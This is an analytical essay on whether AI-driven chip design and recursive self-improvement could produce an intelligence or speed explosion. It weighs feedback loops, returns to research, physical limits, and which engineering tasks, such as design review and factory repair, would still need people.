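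In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom models the rate of improvement as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. He supposed that computers had been doubling in capacity under roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance fell in proportion as they improved. Thorstad, again using the 18-fold figure, replies that effort was not constant and concludes that recalcitrance for hardware rose.

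Thorstad is right about effort but wrong about recalcitrance. Effort rose 18-fold, but the number of transistors engineers added each year rose about three-million-fold, so the effort per added transistor fell enormously. The effort per doubling did rise, but Bostrom's formula uses effort per unit. This corrects Thorstad's claim about hardware, though it doesn't show that intelligence became easier to improve.

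Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers is more convincing. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by arguing that a relatively small difference in ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they could design. Thorstad points out that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability, since other people may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

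Yudkowsky had offered different evidence in 2013. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If large gains in intelligence didn't require steeply rising effort from natural selection, they might not require it from engineers. He admitted that this version of the argument was very oversimplified. The problems that are hard for natural selection may also be very different from those that are hard for engineers, so the argument is weak evidence about chips.

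Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is Amdahl's law again, and it applies directly to the hardware version. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds a similar problem in a model of AI software research. Making automated researchers more efficient isn't enough for a lasting acceleration, because the tasks that only people can do eventually limit the pace of research. AI also has to take over those tasks quickly enough.

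Tadepalli's model can produce an explosion without ever reaching full automation, so a bottleneck only has to keep shrinking fast enough, even if it never disappears. This argument applies better to human thinking than to the time a wafer spends in a factory, which machines can't reduce simply by becoming more capable.

Thorstad also expects physical limits to interfere. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them together risks overheating, and new factories cost billions of dollars. *Sustained Strong Recursion* considers a case in which Moore's law stalls for ten years before a breakthrough. Engineers running at 64 times human speed would get through ten subjective years in about eight weeks, so the delay would hardly matter. This reply assumes that the limit can be overcome, and that the breakthrough needs mainly thought, or experiments that also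 run 64 times as fast.

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but it would be strange to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, exponential increases in computing power produced only roughly linear gains in performance.

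A speed explosion doesn't need intelligence to increase, so this objection applies only if faster hardware fails to speed up research. Whether growth is linear also depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, each extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a measure related to intelligence that had grown exponentially. Tadepalli uses what is now a reasonable candidate, the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. That length has doubled every four to seven months. But developers were improving their software and using more computing power over the same period, so we can't tell from the trend how much of the gain came from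 better chips.

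## Would hardware or software carry machines past human intelligence?

Software would probably carry machines past human intelligence before hardware did. Developers can train an improved AI model in about three months on computers they already have, but a new chip takes years to reach those computers. How far software can improve without new hardware is uncertain, though, and if it stalls, further progress would have to wait for better chips or more of them.

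### Why a faster machine need not be more intelligent

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagined a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world and considered what would happen to them as their computers got faster.

If the new computers speed up the whole simulation equally, the programs think faster, but everything around them also happens faster. They notice no change and make the same decisions as before. If they could see the real world, it would seem to slow down.

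If the programs speed up and nothing else does, they have more time to think about each observation. This should improve their decisions, but they get less new information per hour of thought. Machines that design chips would be in this position. At a thousand times human speed, they would experience a six-month wait for a test chip as 500 years. They could keep reanalyzing old measurements, but eventually they would have nothing left to learn from them.

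The owners could also use the new computers to run more programs at the old speed. A larger society of programs would invent more things per year, though no single program would become more intelligent. Hutter notes that an ant colony seems more intelligent than one ant, but he doesn't assume that groups keep getting more intelligent as they grow. He also sees no clear link between how many people make a decision and how intelligent it is.

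*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarizes a similar argument by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, that a dog would never beat a decent human at chess, no matter how fast it thought. This is a good objection to the idea that speed alone is enough. But the machines in the hardware version start with an engineer's abilities, and unlike a dog, they could spend the extra time writing better AI software. Speed would then lead to greater intelligence, if better software is possible and the machines can find it.

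### How computing power becomes capability

Better chips also help more directly, because developers can use the extra computing power for larger training runs, longer reasoning or more copies.

A larger training run usually produces a more capable model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. By its figures, doubling the computing power used for training adds about 4.5 points. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The gain per doubling has stayed similar as computing power has grown by many factors of ten. Steadily improving chips would therefore make models steadily more capable, but the improvement would accelerate only if the doublings came faster.

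A finished model can also use more computing power on each question, for example by working through more steps before it answers. Hutter points out that many AI programs give better answers the longer they run. Some of them would find the best possible answer to simple, well-defined problems if they could run forever, but on realistic learning problems they tend to level off before reaching it.

The third option is to run more copies. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, says in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that the number of top human researchers behind the biggest AI innovations might be only in the "double digits". A company with an AI system as capable as those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies of it.

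To some extent, a company can choose between running more copies of a model and training a more capable one. Estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite imply that one extra point on the index helps research as much as running roughly 16 to 35 percent more copies. Doubling the training compute would then help about as much as running two to four times as many copies of the old model. These figures are rough because they combine two studies of different tasks and different generations of models.

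### The three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) divides the scenario into three feedback loops. In each, AI improves something that then makes AI more capable. The paper measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. Software that needs half the computing power for the same result therefore counts as much as a chip twice as powerful.

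In the software loop, AI improves its own training methods and data, and finds ways to get more out of finished models. In the chip-technology loop, AI does all the thinking about chip design and process technology that researchers now do at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML (which makes the machines that print circuits onto chips). In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories, and even mine the raw materials, to make more chips rather than better ones.

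| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Delay in each round | Chance of accelerating by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All AI research | About 3 months | About 50% | About 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | All research on computing hardware | Many months | About 65% | About 6 factors of ten |
| Chip production | All labor in building and running chip factories | Years | About 80% | About 5 factors of ten |

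Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first because it happens entirely on computers. AI companies can also observe their own researchers at work and generate the data they need to automate that work. And since software gives the quickest results, anyone who wants fast progress has a reason to start there.

Chip research is harder to automate. Its experiments happen in the physical world, its tasks are more varied, and much of the knowledge passes from experienced researchers to their apprentices at companies that don't develop AI. Chip production comes last because it needs advanced robots, and robotics has advanced relatively slowly compared with other areas of AI.

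The three-month delay for software is roughly the time it takes to train a leading model from scratch. Developers can improve a finished model much faster than that.

Davidson and colleagues say chip factories can often start on a new design within weeks but take much longer to make enough chips to matter. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months. If the number of chips in use has grown at the same rate, manufacturers would need about a year to make as many new chips as are already in use. A developer could shorten this wait by using a larger share of the new chips for its biggest training runs.

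"Many months" is reasonable for a finished design on an existing manufacturing process but too optimistic for a new process, which takes five to seven years. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that ASML's research takes longer to have an effect than chip design does, because somebody has to build the new machines and install them in factories.

### Would each loop accelerate?

The table gives estimates of the chance that, once AI has taken over all the work in a loop, each advance would come sooner than the last. This requires the returns to research, r, to be above 1. The estimates leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so the overall chance of acceleration is lower.

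For software, Davidson and colleagues use Epoch AI estimates that put r between 0.8 and 3.5, depending on the field. They also cite an estimate of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The central estimate is barely above 1 and the range extends well to either side of 1, so 50 percent is a fair reflection of the uncertainty.

Hutter was more skeptical and thought an intelligence explosion on a fixed amount of computing power was implausible, even with better algorithms. Software has improved since then. Cunningham and colleagues say that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700. But researchers found these algorithms while their computing power was growing quickly, so the improvement doesn't show that they could have found them on fixed hardware.

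Greater efficiency is also not the same as greater intelligence. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that many recent models describe an "efficiency explosion", in which AI gets cheaper to run, so a company can use more of it. These models could underestimate what would happen, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. Still, we can't use a calculation about cheap labor to work out how quickly intelligence would rise.

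The 65 percent estimate for chip technology relies on a historical r of about 5, measured in computing power per dollar. Davidson and colleagues expect r to be lower in future, because AI would contribute only thinking and chips are nearing their physical limits, but they still think it will probably be above 1. I would put the probability lower, because TSMC's forecast for its A14 process implies an r of only about 1.

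The argument for chip production is simpler. If robots could build everything a chip factory needs, including more robots, then twice as many robots could build twice as much. Growth would not slow down, and any improvement in the robots would speed it up. Scarce raw materials could slow it, though Davidson and colleagues say innovation has more than made up for such shortages in the past. The difficult part is building robots that can do every job in the supply chain, and the 80 percent figure is based on the assumption that somebody has already done this.

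They put the chance of acceleration at about 75 percent if the software and chip-technology loops run together, and about 90 percent if chip production is added. They call these numbers "very rough".

### How far away are the limits?

An accelerating loop must eventually stop. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) explains how the estimates of the room for improvement were calculated.

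*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates how much more efficient AI software could become by comparing it with the human brain. A lifetime of human learning takes about 10^24 calculations, and the report assumes that a future GPT-6 would need 10^29. If each of the model's calculations were as useful as one of the brain's, the model would be 100,000 times less efficient, which leaves room for five factors of ten of improvement. Software could also do better than the brain, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution may not have found the best way to learn. The report allows another four to ten factors of ten for this, which makes nine to fifteen in total, with a midpoint of twelve. Its summary gives about thirteen, but the rest of the report uses twelve.

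This is the least reliable of the three estimates. Nobody knows how to compare a calculation in a brain with one in a computer, and nobody has built software that learns as efficiently as a person, let alone ten million times more efficiently. The estimate also leaves out ways to improve AI other than making training more efficient.

The chip estimate has a firmer basis in physics. Erasing one bit of information uses a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, which allows at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. The authors assume that one simple calculation erases about ten bits:

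3 × 10^20 erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per calculation = 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule

Today's chips reach about 10^13, so they could improve about three-million-fold, or roughly six and a half factors of ten. Rounding down to six gives about 20 doublings. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle go further.

The inventor Jeff Hawkins has argued that computers able to design faster computers would soon run into limits, and would end up where human engineers would have got to anyway. A limit of twenty doublings would be high, since it would make chips a million times as efficient. But according to Epoch AI, the current approach to making chips allows only about a 200-fold improvement, or between seven and eight doublings, and going further would require a new kind of technology. The limit Hawkins describes could therefore be quite low in practice for machines that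 are good at designing circuits but can't invent a new way to make them.

In the earlier example with a six-month fixed delay, the machines would reach the limits of the current approach in about seven years. All twenty doublings would take about thirteen years if none got harder. Each doubling of efficiency would let a chip's owner run more copies on the same electricity, but wouldn't necessarily make any single copy run faster.

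Energy supply limits chip production. AI chips use about 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity, and the calculation here assumes that this share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy available to the economy about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would allow 300,000 times as many chips of the same efficiency, or about five factors of ten. Capturing all of the sun's energy in space would add another nine factors of ten. The calculation doesn't include materials, or whether people would agree to cover the planet with solar panels.

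Davidson and colleagues count each thousandfold increase in effective compute as a jump in capability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Software has room for about four such jumps, chip technology for two, and chip production on Earth for about two more. These figures assume that the recent relationship between computing power and capability continues far beyond anything developers have tested.

Machine intelligence might not keep growing, because intelligence itself could have an upper limit. For example, a program that never makes a mistake at tic-tac-toe would play no better on a computer a million times as fast. Hutter defines intelligence mathematically as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and on this definition there is a highest possible score. He doubts that people are already close to it but can't rule it out. He also suggests that near the top, a tiny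 difference in score might still decide who wins a competition.

### Which would come first?

An advanced chip takes three to five years to develop, in which time software developers could complete 12 to 20 three-month training runs. If AI took over software research and chip design on the same day, it could therefore pass human level on existing chips before the first generation of chips it designed was in use.

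A minimum training time, like factory time, would rule out a finite end date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that this holds however much AI gains in each round. Growth could still be very fast. If each three-month round squared a system's score, a score of 2 would become 65,536 after a year.

Whether software could keep improving like this depends partly on how much hardware it needs for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. A million AI researchers sharing the same number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. New algorithms may also need larger training runs before they improve results. The paper cites an estimate that algorithms for the main stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but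 only 1.5-fold at small scale.

Software doesn't have to wait for a new generation of chips, because manufacturers can make more of the current one. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, with people still doing most of the work.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways the loops could combine. In their gradual scenario, software and chip technology together aren't enough for acceleration, so progress depends on building factories. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up over time. In the bumpy scenario, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and the next acceleration has to wait for hardware. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI is good enough to shorten the delays in making chips.

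The four-year timetable most closely matches the period after software progress stalls in the bumpy scenario. By then, though, the machines designing the chips might already be more intelligent than human engineers.

### Is AI speeding up AI research yet?

AI already does much of the programming at the companies that develop it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a change from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that can write entire files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic says that its Claude models now write 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before it introduced its coding agent, and that code output per person has risen eightfold.

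More code doesn't necessarily mean more research. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Both figures are self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

Some evidence goes beyond programming. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64 percent of comparisons, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that its researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much the agents speed up research.

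Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much AI would have to help before progress could keep accelerating without any increase in human labor or computing power. They assume that doubling research effort doubles the efficiency of algorithms, because both have been roughly tripling each year. Doubling efficiency then adds about 4.5 points to the capabilities index, just as doubling the training compute would. To sustain the acceleration, those 4.5 points have to at least double research effort in turn, which works out at about 15 percent per point:

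1 × 6.5 × (increase in research effort per point) > 1

Here, 1 is the return to research, and 6.5 is the number of points gained when effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7).

The estimate of the real figure assumes that AI did not help researchers in early 2025 and made them four times as productive 16 points later. That is about 9 percent per point, which is too low. An increase of 15 percent per point would have made research about nine times as productive over the same 16 points. With METR's range of 1.4 to 2 times, the increase would be only 2 to 4 percent per point.

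But the threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms have become ten times as efficient each year, not three. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, so nine percent would be enough. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold because companies are running so many agents, which would raise the threshold.

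In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They think several bottlenecks could make an acceleration fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. According to the paper, the gain per point is probably rising, so the current figure could be higher than 9 percent, which is an average since early 2025.

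AI might also be doing only the easy part of the research. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that so far picks only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested agents on NanoGPT, a project in which volunteers had made 82 improvements that together sped up the training of a small language model 33-fold. The Decoder reports that human contributors needed about 16 hours, worth about $2,500, for each further 1 percent improvement. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 to improve on a recent record. At the human rate, $10,000 would pay for an improvement of about 4 percent. AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

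If AI can improve only some parts of the software, the result would be what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose a training run has two steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing power, the run would become only twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on that chip, and any further gain has to come from better hardware or a different algorithm.

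A spurt could also be limited to work that computers can check automatically, such as programming and mathematics. An AI system might get much better at finding efficient algorithms without getting better at deciding which problems are worth solving. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) therefore sets a stricter test for recursive self-improvement. Each system has to help build a successor that can make the next comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and this has to continue from one system to the next. A company whose engineers write more code each year could still fail this test.

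Forecasts differ widely. METR (2025) surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). The median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. The forecasts are compatible, because a system could build its successor without human help but no faster than people do.

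## Which engineering tasks would still need people?

People still do part of nearly every job involved in making an advanced chip, but there is no good argument that any of these jobs will always need a person. The hardest to automate are probably repairing factory equipment and dealing with unexpected failures. Deciding what to build may be easier, at least when machines design computers for their own use.

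AI can take over a large piece of work and still leave a lot for people to do. Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (2026) reports that AI took one night to convert Nvidia's library of small ready-made circuits for use in its graphics processors, a job that used to take eight engineers ten months. But Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said the company was still "a long way" from having AI design a new graphics processor from start to finish.

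### The weak-links argument

The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that a few remaining human tasks could hold back an economy in which machines do everything else. In their model, every task is essential and the scarcest ones limit total output, just as a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. If machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes, output rises by this factor:

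gain = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of total costs that went to those tasks, and σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. In this model σ is below 1, so more of one task can't easily make up for less of another. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the formula gives the same limit as Amdahl's law, but with shares of cost instead of shares of time.

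Software accounts for about 2 percent of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would add about 2 percent to output if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which infinite productivity in half of all paid work would raise output by less than a fifth. If 5 percent of tasks always needed people, automating the other 95 percent would multiply output by about 3.6. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.

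If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. In the fastest simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. In a simulation based on American business as a whole, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent above the existing trend. These results are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in the past, a measurement they call "heroic".

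Their examples of work that people may keep for decades include running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through the night. An economy needs this work, but designing and making chips doesn't depend on it, so weak links of this kind could keep economic growth slow while hardware improves very quickly. Only weak links in chip design, chip manufacturing and the industries that supply them could slow the speed explosion.

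The usual reply is that a bottleneck protects people only until somebody automates it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks, so it's hard to imagine full automation without explosive growth. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that Jones and Tonetti assume new ideas are spread across all tasks, whereas real companies would have a strong incentive to concentrate on the bottlenecks. AI systems could also relieve the shortage of human labor by acting as extra workers. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario, because automation could come earlier than Jones assumes.

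The reply is correct, but it doesn't establish how long the last bottlenecks will remain. Automation could still be slow if the hardest tasks need far more computing power or data than the easiest ones. The only way to find out is to examine the tasks themselves, because the answer can't be inferred from current growth figures. In the simulation based on American business, the paths with and without permanent human tasks are indistinguishable for 75 years.

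### Choosing what to build

Every chip project begins with a decision about what the chip is for, and somebody has to turn that decision into a specification. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can do mathematical operations at enormous speed, but people "must still decide what matrix to invert, what hypothesis to test". Even VerCore and Redwood, the most autonomous chip projects so far, started from instructions that people wrote.

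This describes well how people use computers now, but it doesn't show that machines can't make such choices. AI already helps with some of them. Kumar (2026), in *Chipmakers turn to AI to speed design, verification and defect detection*, quotes Prakash Raghavendra of the chipmaker AMD, who says that AI can optimize a program and recognize when it can't run any faster on the existing chip. His hardware colleagues can then use that information to decide what to change.

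The speed explosion makes the choice easier because the machines are designing computers for their own use. They don't have to guess what strangers will want, and they can measure exactly where their present computer wastes time. They would still have to weigh speed against cost and electricity use. They might also be wrong about how their own software will change, though shorter hardware generations would require less guessing.

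Someone may still have to give the machines a goal, such as doing as much useful research as possible per dollar. But a person could do this once, and the machines could derive the specifications for many generations from it, so this would hardly be a continuing need for human engineers. Whether people should have the authority to change the goal later is a separate question from whether the work would still require their abilities.

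A fair test would give an AI system and several experienced human teams the same budget and general purpose, but no specification, and let each choose an architecture. Researchers could then compare the finished chips on programs written after all the designs had gone to the factory. If the AI system's chips did as well as the human teams' chips over several generations, it would be hard to argue that choosing what to build needs a person.

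### Why review becomes the bottleneck

An AI agent can write several versions of a circuit in a few minutes, but an expert may need days to decide whether one of them is safe to manufacture. 凤凰网's *AI会取代芯片工程师？* ("Will AI replace chip engineers?", 2026), a Chinese article based on one from the trade site SemiWiki, calls this the engineering version of Amdahl's law, because a person can pay attention to only a few things at a time. The article concludes that AI will not replace chip engineers.

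The article's main concern is designs that are almost right, because an obviously broken one fails its first test. A software company can often withdraw a faulty update, but a subtle flaw in a chip may require a new set of masks and another manufacturing run. Navin Bishnoi of the chip company Marvell told Kumar that failing to get a design right the first time can cause delays costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

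The figures in the next table are illustrative. They are for a hypothetical design that takes 100 weeks, with review by people making up 10 percent of the work.

| What changes | Other design work | Human review | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 weeks | 10 weeks | 100 weeks | None |
| Machines do the other work 10 times faster | 9 weeks | 10 weeks | 19 weeks | 5.3 times |
| Machines do it 100 times faster | 0.9 weeks | 10 weeks | 10.9 weeks | 9.2 times |
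| Machines do it instantly | 0 | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 10 times |
| Instantly, and automated checks halve the review | 0 | 5 weeks | 5 weeks | 20 times |
| Instantly, but people review three designs instead of one | 0 | 30 weeks | 30 weeks | 3.3 times |

As long as people still do the review and it takes ten weeks, no machine can make the design process more than ten times as fast. The last row shows that if engineers review more designs because machines produce more, they lose much of the time the machines saved.

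*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes the same argument about the whole economy. It claims that growth is limited mainly by the cost of having people check work, rather than the cost of having machines do it.

Over a whole hardware generation, though, human review might add less time than manufacturing. In the earlier example, with 18 months of design and six months of fixed delay, human review would take 1.8 months. A generation could then take as little as 7.8 months, compared with six months if machines did the review too. Human review would take longer than manufacturing only if the factory became much faster, for example if Rapidus managed to make and package urgent orders in 43 days.

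### What proofs and tests can take over

Much of the review doesn't need an expert. Tests show that a circuit gives the right answer in the cases tried, while a mathematical proof can show that it has a certain property in every possible case, for example that two parts of the chip never write to the same memory location at once. Once software has proved this, an engineer doesn't have to look for exceptions.

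AI agents can also do much of the work that follows a failed test. Synopsys's agent reads the error logs, groups similar errors, suggests a cause and looks for evidence of it in the recorded signals. It then rewrites the faulty logic, tests the repair and lists the changes for an engineer. The Chinese article recommends having several agents investigate competing explanations while another system rejects the weak ones, so people would see only the best-supported results.

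Companies haven't gone nearly this far in practice. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8 percent of survey participants used AI (counting older machine-learning methods) for verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9 percent described it as broadly integrated across the whole process. The main obstacles, which did not include cost, were connecting AI to existing tools, getting good data, and trusting or understanding the results.

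No proof can show that the specification itself is right. Suppose it requires a chip to slow down when its temperature sensor reads 100 degrees. Software can prove that the circuit always does this, but if the sensor is too far from the hottest part of the chip, the chip will still overheat. Siemens EDA warns that a product can fail even after every formal proof has succeeded, because the failure may come from an interaction that nobody wrote down.

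SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* reports that functional faults, meaning faults in what the circuit does, were the leading cause of repeat tape-outs in the 2022 survey, followed by problems with analog circuits and power consumption. A circuit can do the wrong thing because its designer made a mistake or because the designer correctly followed a bad specification. Proofs help much more with designers' mistakes than with bad specifications.

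A machine could also question the specification. It could compare the requirements with those of earlier chips, run real programs on a simulated version, or ask the customer what an unclear sentence means. But eventually it would have no more documents to check, and the final standard is what the customer wants. Machines building computers for themselves could apply that standard by measuring whether the new computer does their work faster, though they might find out only after paying for the chip.

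Human reviewers miss a lot too, as the 5 percent rate of first-silicon success shows. To replace them, machines only have to miss fewer serious faults for the same money, or make mistakes cheap enough to tolerate. Researchers could test this by planting errors in designs and specifications and comparing what AI and human reviewers find. Results from real tape-outs would be even more convincing.

### What the companies say about human approval

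Synopsys most clearly defends a permanent human role. Its chief executive, Ghazi (2025), writes in *How AgentEngineer™ Technology Will Transform Engineering Workflows* that engineers "will and must always be in the loop". Even at Level 5, he expects engineers to set the requirements and check the agents' progress at agreed points. Their job would change from making decisions to validating them.

Synopsys said much the same when it launched its latest agents in September 2026. Anand Thiruvengadam, one of its product managers, told Tom's Hardware that "the crucial approval checkpoints are still going to be human-driven". But the company also says customers can reduce human intervention as they become more confident in the agents. In July, Synopsys (2026) had advertised a "fully autonomous" agent that manages other agents throughout verification. Customers who keep reducing intervention could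 end up with very few checkpoints, and their engineers might do little more than sign off on the design before tape-out.

*Generative and Agentic AI in Chip Design Explained* (Tabet, 2026) predicts that customers will lease or buy "AgentEngineers" from Synopsys, while people keep the decisions about architecture, tradeoffs and risk. Synopsys has a commercial interest in both parts of this prediction. It wants to sell agents as additional workers, but the engineers who choose its software are unlikely to welcome a product that promises to replace them. Human approval also leaves responsibility for a failed chip with the customer. None of this is evidence that machines couldn't make those decisions.

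Others in the industry agree with Synopsys. SemiWiki reports that nobody on a recent industry panel thought fully autonomous tape-outs were imminent, and that most panelists wanted people to supervise the agents, mainly because language models can produce plausible but wrong designs whose errors stay hidden until late in the project. This is a good reason to keep reviewers now, but it gets weaker as models become more reliable. Foster, at Siemens EDA, is more cautious than Ghazi about the long term. In *Agentic AI tackles RTL verification's productivity gap*, he argues that engineers should be firmly in control today and that agents may take on more later, if companies can validate them thoroughly.

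Ricursive Intelligence is aiming for chip design without human designers. Sequoia Capital, which has invested in the company, says in *Ricursive Intelligence* that clients will choose the tradeoffs that matter to them and receive a design ready to manufacture. Sequoia calls this "designless", by analogy with "fabless" companies such as Nvidia, which sell chips without owning factories.

The analogy is less radical than it sounds because Nvidia, which has no factories, relies on TSMC to run them, and TSMC has many engineers of its own. A designless customer might likewise depend on engineers at Ricursive. The plan also leaves the choice of tradeoffs to the client, so even if it succeeds, it would not show that machines can decide which chip to build, only that they can design one to a client's requirements.

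### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Experienced engineers know a lot that isn't in any manual, such as which shortcut caused trouble on an earlier chip or which warning from the design software they can safely ignore. Cadence gives the example of an engineer who says "we tried that in 2019 and here's why it broke", and claims that an agent can't supply this judgment.

Synopsys' *Teaching Agentic AI to Think Like an Engineer* agrees that experts make decisions "that do not live in a spec", but proposes recording their reasoning and teaching it to agents. Siemens' *Agentic IC design* (2025) reports that members of an industry panel were already getting measurable benefits from systems that capture undocumented knowledge. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the panelists were all using AI agents in chip design and the report gives no measurements.

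Some of this knowledge is secret rather than unwritten. Shisheer Kotha, who works on AI at the memory-chip maker Micron, told Kumar that most of the company's chips and circuits aren't public knowledge, and that only 20 percent of the data in its models is public. Micron alone can train a model on the rest. Secrecy therefore limits who can automate the work, but it doesn't show that the work needs a person.

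Knowledge that was never written down is harder to transfer, but machines may not need to get all of it from people. An agent that works on a project can record every failed attempt and why it failed, and the next agent can search that record. After a few chips, the machines would have their own version of the 2019 story, though they would have to learn some of its lessons from failed chips, which are expensive.

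Engineers may also lose this knowledge as machines gain it. Junior engineers traditionally develop intuition through years of routine design and debugging, work that companies are now giving to agents. The Chinese article argues that companies will have to teach the basics deliberately, because they can safely delegate work only to the extent that engineers can still recognize a failure. If they don't, human review could become less useful long before it becomes unnecessary.

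To measure how much unwritten knowledge matters, a company could give AI agents real problems from its past, with the solutions removed from its records, and compare the agents with veterans who had never seen those problems. If the veterans consistently did better even when the agents had all the company's remaining documents, those documents would be missing something important.

### Physical work in factories

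A chip factory needs people to install equipment, replace worn parts and repair broken machines. This work is often irregular. A technician may have to reach into a crowded machine, feel that a connection is loose, and fix it without contaminating anything nearby. Robots are good at repeating the same movement in the same place but much worse at this sort of job.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds an economic model around this difficulty. Moravec's paradox is the observation that physical skills are often harder for machines than the reasoning people find difficult. The model assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks, so growth can't continue forever unless the economy does more of them or they become ever more valuable.

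Whether people keep physical jobs depends on how much computing power the economy has. If it's limited, people can keep these jobs because automating them would use too much of it. If computing power grows without limit, people keep them only if automating at least one essential task would take infinite computing power.

The cost of automating this work is much more likely to be high than infinite. A human technician is a physical system that does the job with ordinary senses and a modest amount of energy, so a machine should be able to do it at some finite cost. If that cost is high, the process could run without people, but employing them might be cheaper for a long time.

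Human technicians would also slow the process less than human reviewers would, because a factory can hire more technicians to repair several machines at once. Their repairs would still add to the fixed delay.

The evidence to look for is a leading-edge chip factory that runs for a year without anybody going inside. Robots would have to deal with breakdowns, install a new type of machine and get it working, as well as move wafers, which advanced factories already do automatically. Someone would also have to show that the factory's equipment makers could work the same way, because otherwise the people would just have moved elsewhere in the supply chain.

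### Failures nobody expected

Some faults appear only when a finished chip is tested. Siemens EDA found that firmware, security and power problems all contributed to redesigns. Separate teams may check firmware, security and power, with no team responsible for how they work together.

Unforeseen failures are a better reason to keep engineers than ordinary review is. People can't write tests for problems they haven't imagined, and an AI system may have seen nothing similar in training. Somebody has to notice that the results look odd, work out which assumption is wrong, and decide whether to stop production before the cause is known.

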